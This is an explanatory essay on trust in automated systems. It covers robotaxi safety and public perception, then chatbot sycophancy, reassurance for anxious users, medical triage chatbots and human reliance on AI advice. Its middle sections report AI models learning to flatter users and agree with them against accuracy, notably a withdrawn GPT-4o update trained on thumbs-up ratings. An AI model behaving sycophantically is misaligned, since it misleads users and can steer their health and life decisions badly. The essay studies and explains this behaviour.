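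The trouble came from cars requesting help at thousands of intersections at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so cars hardly wait. If an outage raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer, perhaps in the middle of an intersection. The real numbers aren't public, but Waymo confirmed a backlog. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's admission that the delays contributed to congestion.

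Videos of stranded cars with flashing hazard lights spread quickly, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Meanwhile, Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and no one was hurt. Slotkin points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and those deaths didn't make the news. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told him that the company had an interpretation problem rather than a performance problem.

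Stopping when in doubt probably kept the risk of a collision low, and people who read the videos as evidence of dangerous driving were mistaken. But 7,000 crossings are far too few to establish how safe the cars were that night. Even if one crossing in 10,000 injured someone, there would be about a 50% chance of no injuries in 7,000 crossings. The evidence for Waymo's safety comes from its millions of miles of ordinary driving.

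The cars also blocked streets while, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), hundreds of police and fire crews were out directing traffic. If a stalled car made an ambulance late, a crash count wouldn't include the patient. Waymo changed its software afterwards, which it wouldn't have needed to do if the only problem had been how people interpreted the videos.

### One mistake, thousands of cars

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that determined their pay. People who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

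Later research limits the idea. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. That preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. So people don't dislike machines in general, but a robotaxi is a hard case because its passengers can't adjust the steering, they notice its mistakes, and many compare it with their own driving.

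Some of this aversion is also sensible. If one Waymo enters a closed freeway, thousands of others with the same software might do so too, whereas one taxi driver's mistake is little evidence about other taxi drivers. A recall also has to cover the whole fleet. The head of an American road safety association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge these cars by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video". That is the right way to estimate the overall injury rate, but a video can reveal a fault that every car shares before it hurts anyone. Shared software also has an advantage, because one good update can fix every car, while human drivers have to learn separately.

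In an early 2025 AAA survey, 13% of U.S. drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Slotkin reports that people who have ridden in driverless cars are far more confident in them than people who haven't. He takes this as a sign that exposure closes the gap between how safe the cars are and how safe they feel, but people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them. A fair test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and later compare their confidence with that of people who got no offer.

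Riding in driverless cars gives people some relevant experience, but serious crashes are too rare for people to learn their rate from riding. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, a person would ride more than four million miles, on average, between serious crashes.

### Smooth driving and safe driving

Passengers judge a car mostly by how it moves. For much of a trip, the same driving is both comfortable and safe, because a car that keeps its distance and detects hazards early rarely has to brake hard. Comfort and safety conflict when the car can't reliably predict what will happen next.

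Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a pedestrian who may step into the road. Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 45 metres. Emergency braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 13. If the developers set the car to avoid harsh braking, it has to start braking 45 metres away, when it is still unclear whether the pedestrian will cross. It will slow down for many people who were never going to cross, which annoys passengers and the drivers behind. If it waits until 13 metres, most trips will be smoother, but a few will include a frightening stop with no room to spare. A system that learned only from passenger ratings could learn to brake late, because passengers notice each unnecessary stop but almost never experience a collision that braking earlier might have prevented.

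Following distance involves a similar choice. A two-second gap at 30 mph is about 27 metres, enough for another car to pull into. When one does, the robotaxi has to drop back again. A shorter gap would discourage drivers from cutting in and might make the robotaxi feel more competent, but it would leave less time to react.

People aren't always good judges of the driving style they would like. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Chandrayee Basu and colleagues let people experience several styles in a driving simulator. Participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, although they tended to choose the style they thought was their own. This suggests that cautious driving needn't put passengers off, but the simulator couldn't reproduce the embarrassment of holding up real traffic.

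Slotkin felt something like that in January 2026, a month after publicly arguing that resistance to driverless cars was costing lives. His Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there when the light turned green, while another car went around it. The screen showed that the Waymo had detected the dumpster, and he was in no danger, but he kept feeling that the car was broken. A message saying it was waiting for a remote worker might have reassured him, and the car could have shown it without driving any less carefully.

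### Do other people take advantage?

Complacency may no longer be a problem among passengers, but people outside the car can still change how they behave around it. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that if cars always yield, pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity. This is risk compensation by people who don't own the safety device. All the conditions that make it likely are present, since pedestrians can recognize a Waymo, they save time by crossing, and fear is what holds them back.

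An early field experiment found little sign of the habit Millard-Ball described. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car seemed to be driving itself. Most pedestrians crossed much as they would in front of any car. But they had no experience of such cars, and the habit would take time to develop.

Waymo's crash record provides an indirect test of whether pedestrians take more risks around driverless cars. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark predicted. That figure includes the effect of any extra risks pedestrians took around them, so any such behavior has so far offset only part of the benefit. The record can't show whether someone who gets used to stepping out in front of Waymos later does the same in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone, because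 any resulting injury would be counted against the human driver.

Drivers behind a Waymo might also follow too closely or lose patience when it stops. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, another car ran into the back of a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, while a Waymo ran into another car in only 2. Per mile, though, Waymos were hit from behind about 40% less often than human drivers were. That estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be close to zero, but there is no sign of an increase. Being hit from behind made up a larger share of Waymo's crashes (20%, compared with 11% for human drivers) mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds.

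### The seat-belt interlock and Cruise

People can hate a technology even when its safety figures are good. Congress outlawed the 1974 seat-belt interlock within a year. Victor, who worked on driver-attention systems at Volvo before joining Waymo, told Slotkin that the backlash against the interlock delayed the adoption of car safety technology by years. Drivers had to deal with the interlock on every trip, but few ever had a crash in which it saved them.

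Early airbags, by contrast, inflated so forcefully that they killed some children and small adults in minor crashes. Regulators let manufacturers reduce the force, and later airbags adjusted to the person in the seat. Slotkin concludes that people were right that airbags were dangerous but misjudged how dangerous. Reassuring them without changing the airbags would have been a mistake.

The failure of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had more to do with honesty. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over. The car didn't detect her underneath it. It was programmed to pull over after a collision, so it drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise then left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators.

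California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company's chief executive and other leaders resigned. Cruise later admitted responsibility, paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted three years of federal oversight. General Motors eventually closed it down. The dragging alone would have seriously damaged public confidence, so the cover-up can't explain the whole collapse. But by omitting the dragging, Cruise gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it told them, on top of the dangerous software fault they would have had to deal with anyway.

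Slotkin contrasts this with the University of Michigan's hospitals, which in 2001 began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. People had feared more claims and lawsuits, but both fell. A comparison over time can't prove that disclosure caused the drop, but it suggests that admitting mistakes needn't be ruinous.

### When distrust is reasonable

Slotkin concludes that feeling safe is "part of the safety problem", and Thomas Lee, a doctor who studies patients' experience, wants robotaxi companies to measure it and publish the results, as they do with crashes. Lee's evidence comes from hospitals, where patients who feel disrespected are more likely to be readmitted, even after adjusting for their diagnoses. But patients affect their own recovery by doing their exercises and reporting complications, while a robotaxi passenger has no comparable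 influence on the driving. Passengers' feelings matter mainly because they determine who rides and what voters will allow, so the case for measuring them is good but narrower than in medicine.

Slotkin's account doesn't fully address the good reasons people have to be cautious about a new safety record when the company supplies the mileage, keeps changing the software and expands to new kinds of road. People have also seen Cruise mislead its regulators.

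For Waymo to have been no safer than human drivers in the IIHS study, it would have had to either drive about 16 million miles while reporting 50 million, or conceal more than two-thirds of its police-reportable crashes. Neither is plausible, because the cars film their surroundings and hit other people's property. The reduction in serious crashes may not be exactly 95%, but Waymos are unlikely to be more dangerous than average drivers on the city streets where they have driven most.

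That confidence doesn't extend to freeways or to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. Refusing a ride from one of those companies may make someone safer or less safe. Slotkin and the IIHS researchers want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage, which would give the public better evidence than a company's reputation.

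## Chatbots and decision aids that reassure

Chatbot developers have even more reason to be tempted to optimize for approval than developers of route planners have to optimize for comfort. A robotaxi's bad driving eventually shows up in crash reports, but a chatbot's developer seldom learns what happened to someone who followed its bad advice. The developer can see within seconds, however, whether that person pressed the thumbs-up button.

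### How a model learns to please

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers or choose the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they preferred.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings can teach it to please them most on the questions they are least able to check. Suppose a user is mistaken, and raters give 0.3 points to an answer that agrees with the user and 1 point to a correct answer, but only if they can tell it is correct. For simple arithmetic, they might be able to tell 90% of the time, so a correction would earn 0.9 points on average and training would favour it. For a rare drug interaction, they might be able to tell only 10% of the time, so a correction would earn 0.1 points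 on average and training would favour agreement. Raters who take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge would also reward that tone.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that models tended to repeat users' stated political and philosophical views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for a cause in the ratings Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers.

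Recent work suggests approval is only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often each model sided with an opinion the user had stated.

| Model | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
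| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across this test and two others, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But models may also become sycophantic earlier in training, because developers take some of the example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise found only a slight average preference for more validating answers in three sets of human preferences, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

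### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The usual tests gave good results before the release, but none tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

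OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users rate an answer before they act on it, for example by quitting a job or stopping a medicine, so a larger trial of the same kind would have measured their enthusiasm more precisely but still missed the harm that came later.

### How often models still agree

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. On one set of opinion questions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time by default and 55% with an instruction to put accuracy first. A model that ignored users' views would agree half the time if those views were evenly split between two answers. On factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, the model's accuracy was 60% by default, 82% with the accuracy instruction,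 and 9% with an instruction to put agreement first. Developers can therefore change a model's sycophancy substantially with a few lines of instructions.

A model's response to a wrong suggestion also depends on how the user presents it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes tests of current models on probability questions. Two kinds of misleading suggestion reduced performance by 7% and 11% on average. A wrong answer with a justification written by another model reduced it by 34%, and some of the best models were among the most vulnerable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which rewording a statement as a question substantially changed measured sycophancy. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a particular user.

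### What agreement does to people's judgment

A chatbot's agreement matters most when the user is wrong about something important, such as who is at fault in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

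The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or one that challenged them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. In the *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and reach the same conclusion.

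These experiments compared two chatbots, so they can't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot's help.

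The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would drive people further apart. People also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit but didn't make people more polarized than they were without help.

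Both findings are plausible. In an investment task, the chatbot has the rules and can add facts that the person overlooked, even if it also praises them. In a quarrel, it gets only one side's account, and the agreeable model in the conflict experiments seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. Flattery probably does more damage when the user doesn't want to supply the missing information.

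There also seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, 398 people discussed policy or got feedback on their writing, and extra flattery didn't significantly improve ratings. But people found the accuracy-first model less respectful and less satisfying than the default one, and trusted it less, although their finished writing was equally good. Developers who want users' approval may therefore keep sycophancy at roughly its present level, since adding much more might not help and removing it could make their models less popular.

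### Reassurance that keeps a fear alive

Reassurance can do harm even when it is true. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress. A man with OCD who fears he left the stove on may ask his wife whether it is off. She says yes and he feels better, but minutes later he wonders whether she really looked.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with severe health anxiety for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017). Sixteen of the 20 sought reassurance every day. All those with OCD said it usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety said so. In both groups the relief was short, and the same doubts came back.

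The standard psychological treatment for OCD interrupts this cycle. The patient faces the feared situation without checking or asking for reassurance, and discovers that the disaster doesn't happen and that the anxiety is bearable. If someone reassures the patient first, the patient learns only that it was safe this time because somebody said so.

Relatives eventually tire of giving reassurance or learn from a therapist to stop, but a chatbot will give it at any hour, as often and in as much detail as the patient wants. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that a chatbot may therefore interfere with treatment more than a relative would. They acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance weakens what patients learn from treatment.

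The existing evidence mainly shows that some people use chatbots to seek reassurance. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examines 100 posts about AI from an online OCD forum. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI, such as asking for reassurance, confessing or having it make decisions. One person's friends thought the symptoms had improved because they were no longer being asked questions, but the person was taking all of them to ChatGPT. Another reported that ChatGPT had begun refusing to reassure them. The posts can't show how common any of this is, since people who have no trouble with chatbots have little reason to write about them there.

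A more cautious chatbot isn't necessarily better. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice, warns that telling people to monitor unlikely symptoms can increase anxiety and compulsive checking. "It is probably nothing, but see a doctor to be safe" briefly relieves an anxious person but also gives them a new reason to worry. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, recommends building in a stopping point for repeated questions.

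### When the danger is real

The wrong reassurance delays help for someone in danger. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 60 invented patients, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice with the judgment of three doctors. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

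ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with impending respiratory failure, or with a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. According to Digital Health Insights, its explanations sometimes mentioned dangerous signs that its advice didn't reflect. In borderline cases, it tended to recommend less urgent care if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Warnings about suicide also appeared inconsistently, according to NDTV (2026).

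A general habit of reassurance doesn't explain these errors, because the advice was too alarming for most people with minor problems. It seems to have drifted towards a middle option, an appointment in a day or two, which sounds sensible for almost anything. User ratings would be a poor way to find this fault. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, and 10 have an emergency while 600 have something that can wait. At the rates in the audit, about 390 would seek care sooner than they needed to and 5 would wait when they shouldn't. Those 5 would hardly affect the average rating, especially if they rated the calming answer before they got worse. Real patients may differ from the invented ones, and the audit tested an early version of the product.

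### Emotional dependence

People can also come to rely on a chatbot for comfort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using the system in place of one's own judgment or other people. A person could become overdependent even if every answer were correct.

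In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it had then, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Yang and colleagues note that sycophancy has been linked to reinforced delusions and several deaths, which led to lawsuits against OpenAI. They also note that some users who depended on GPT-4o protested about losing it.

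A 2025 experiment had less dramatic results. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, and these had smaller and less consistent effects.

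### A second opinion that replaces the first look

In a 2022 study, Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests produced fewer security flaws.

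It's easy to see why the programmers felt safe. A login page can work for every honest user and still let an attacker in, so trying it out is reassuring but doesn't reveal the flaw. However, in another early experiment, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and the assistant increased serious security bugs by at most about 10%.

Those assistants are now obsolete. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 later models 80 coding tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models were better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. Veracode tested the models without programmers, so its figures don't show whether programmers still overestimate the security of code they write with AI help.

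A model may also leave out a danger because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans that each contained a small lung nodule and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two models mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and the other two in about half. When he told them to report only the nodule, none mentioned it.

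A doctor who receives a thorough report on the nodule could easily assume that the rest of the scan is fine. In a separate test with 24 scenarios, Shin had a second model check for omissions, and it restored every missing finding. Radiologists make similar mistakes. In one well-known experiment, 83% of those searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla. Shin also cites research in which doctors did about 40% worse on chest X-rays with wrong advice than with correct advice, whether they thought it came from a computer or a colleague, which suggests that a second opinion can mislead even people who don't especially trust machines.

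Reading the AI's answer first may be part of the problem. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models engineers who look for hazards in a new machine. Alone, an engineer finds 85% of them and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the engineer spends most of the time checking its list and has less time overall. Siddique assumes that this leaves about 10% of the engineer's usual ability to find anything else, so together they find

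0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 68%

If the engineer goes first and the AI then suggests additions, they find

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 90%

The two factors of 0.7 account for the engineer's list influencing the AI and for the engineer rejecting some good suggestions. All these values are assumptions, and the comparison reduces the engineer's time only when the AI goes first. If managers also cut the engineer's time by 40% when the engineer goes first, the engineer finds 51% alone and about 67% with the AI's help. Working first therefore protects the analysis only if the engineer still has enough time to do it.

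### Losing the skill

Decision aids also raise Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI during colonoscopies to spot growths, including adenomas, which doctors remove before they can turn into cancer. In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it.

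This 2025 study is an early sign that doctors lost skill, but it isn't proof. The researchers didn't randomly choose which patients the doctors examined without AI, and the clinics' patients or workload may have changed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which also suggests that something else had changed, since AI usually raises detection. Across 44 randomized trials, doctors with AI found adenomas in about 45% of patients, compared with 37% without it.

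Suppose that AI would have raised the Polish doctors' original rate by the same proportion, to 34.6%, and that the fall to 22.4% without it was entirely due to lost skill. The clinics would then find more adenomas overall as long as they used AI for at least half of their patients. Below that share, they would find fewer than if they had never introduced it. In both cases, a patient whose doctor has to work without the usual software could be worse off.

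### Calm that leads to care

A calm manner can help people get care. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled research on frightening health messages and found that they worked best when people also believed they could do something effective about the danger. Otherwise, strong fear tended to make people defensive. A chatbot that calmly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance now may therefore do more good than one that lists everything that could be wrong, because it reassures the person about what they can do without playing down the danger.

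Halldorsson and Salkovskis make a similar distinction between reassurance and support. Reassurance is meant to make a person more certain that no harm will come, whereas support helps them cope with the distress. The OCD patients who had sought support found it helpful, but seven of the ten people with health anxiety couldn't recall ever seeking it. A chatbot could offer support by acknowledging how frightening the worry is and helping the person resist asking for reassurance again.

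Some chatbots designed for treatment have had good results. *Can I Trust My Body?* cites a trial in which 41 people with panic disorder used either a scripted chatbot or a book, and only the chatbot group's panic became significantly less severe. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, an AI chatbot for mental health, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users with depression. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. There is less evidence for general-purpose chatbots. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care* found only four studies of whether ChatGPT reduces mental health problems, and two of them reported better results than in the control group.

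In the harmful cases, feeling safe leads the person to skip something that would have protected them, such as going to hospital or reviewing the code themselves. In the helpful cases, the person still takes the protective step and may find it easier. Satisfaction scores can't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how pleasant the system is. The Therabot trial could show a benefit because it measured symptoms.

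In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas on breast scans and sorted the scans by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the others. The clinics found 29% more cancers than with the usual two readers for every scan, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial doesn't show how well those radiologists would read scans without the software after using it for several years.

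## Methods for matching trust to reliability

The Swedish clinics used software to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Most people who use a chatbot or a decision aid have to decide for themselves which answers to check, and calibrated trust would help them pick the right ones.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. In this sense, people trust a machine when they expect it to help them reach a goal even though the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Their trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill workers trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them.

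Lee and See also describe resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Trust has poor resolution if someone trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Specificity means trusting the right part of a system, or trusting it at the right moment. A driver might trust a car to stay in its lane but not to notice a stopped truck, and might trust it less in heavy rain.

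### When a check is worth making

If nobody checks an answer, the expected loss is the probability of an error times what the error would cost. A check replaces that loss with the cost of checking. So it is worth checking when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the check. If a check takes 2 minutes and an error costs 60, a check pays off when p is above 2/60, or 3.3%. In other words, people should check whenever accuracy is below 96.7%.

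Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and a system is right in 98% of those and 70% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.4%. The table is based on the assumption that checks catch every error.

| What the person does | Average cost per case, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Never checks | 0.076 × 60 = 4.56 |
| Checks a random fifth of cases | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.56 = 4.05 |
| Always checks | 2.00 |
| Checks only the hard cases | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 60 = 1.36 |

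Someone who knows only that the system is right 92.4% of the time has an accurate view of its average reliability, but should still check every case, at 2 minutes each. Someone who also knows which cases are hard can check only those, which reduces the combined loss from checking time and missed errors by almost a third. Checking the same number of cases at random saves very little. The gain comes from knowing where the errors are, so raising or lowering trust overall wouldn't produce it.

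Real checks miss things. If a check catches only half of the errors, it is worth making only when p is above 6.7%.

### Measuring reliance

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Researchers need to measure both, because someone who accepts every output has an underreliance rate of zero.

Counting how often people agree with a system isn't enough, since they might have reached the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice and let them change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two common measures for this design. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice. For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

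weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, hears 800 from the AI and settles on 700, the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and fully adopting it gives 1.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Lee and See point out that people may trust a machine but not use it because they are short of time or because switching it on is too much trouble. They also cite an experiment in which a questionnaire about complacency would have led a manager to supervise the wrong people, because high scorers caught 53% of an automated system's failures while low scorers caught 19%.

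Chatbots are harder to study than systems that give a single recommendation. A person may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, or keep two sentences of a draft and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people keep and whether they achieve what they wanted. For personal advice, it may take weeks to find out whether they did.

### What people add to a machine's judgment

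*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on how well people and AI did together without much help. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Tasks such as writing showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, but it could have been due to chance. The results also depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. With bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are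 good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The two reliance rates show how a careful person can make a good system worse. Suppose the system with 92.4% accuracy has a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors but also overrules 10% of its right answers, replacing them with wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions is then

0.076 × 0.4 + 0.924 × 0.1 ≈ 12.3%

which is worse than the 7.6% from accepting everything. The reviewer helps only by overruling fewer than about 5% of the right answers.

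Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference on average in the pooled experiments. This is discouraging because they are the most popular remedies, but some versions may still work.

### Confidence scores and hedged answers

A confidence score gives people an estimate of p in each case. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the scores are wrong. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

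The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence scores were accurate. The gain was 7.2 points when the scores were too high, because people followed more wrong advice, and 6.5 points when they were too low, because people rejected more correct advice. Fewer than 30% of the people with misleading scores noticed the problem.

Errors of this size could waste a lot of users' time under the checking rule. If a system reports 97% confidence but is right 87% of the time, a user who believes the score will skip the check. Skipping it saves 2 minutes but loses an expected 7.8 minutes.

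Confidence scores that are right on average may not help users much. Li and colleagues called the AI well calibrated if its average score equalled its accuracy. By that standard, the system in the checking example would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 92.4%, its overall accuracy, for every case, but its users wouldn't know which cases were hard.

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Hedging can help only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and training on human approval may discourage this.

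### Explanations

People often treat an AI's explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking it for bad reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

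The checking rule suggests that explanations should help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. A link to the relevant sentence in a contract can make an answer easier to check, but three paragraphs of plausible reasoning may take longer to check than the contract takes to read.

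Suppose such a link cuts the time for each check in the earlier example from 2 minutes to 20 seconds. Checking is then worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 99.4%, which includes the easy cases. Checking everything would take 20 seconds per case, compared with 1.36 minutes for the best policy without the link. Making checks faster can therefore save more time than teaching people which cases to check. The calculation assumes that the quick check catches every error, which would be false if the link led to a misleading passage.

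### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

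When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had a forced pause. Those who saw it immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had the pause. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so bad advice made people much less accurate even with a forced pause.

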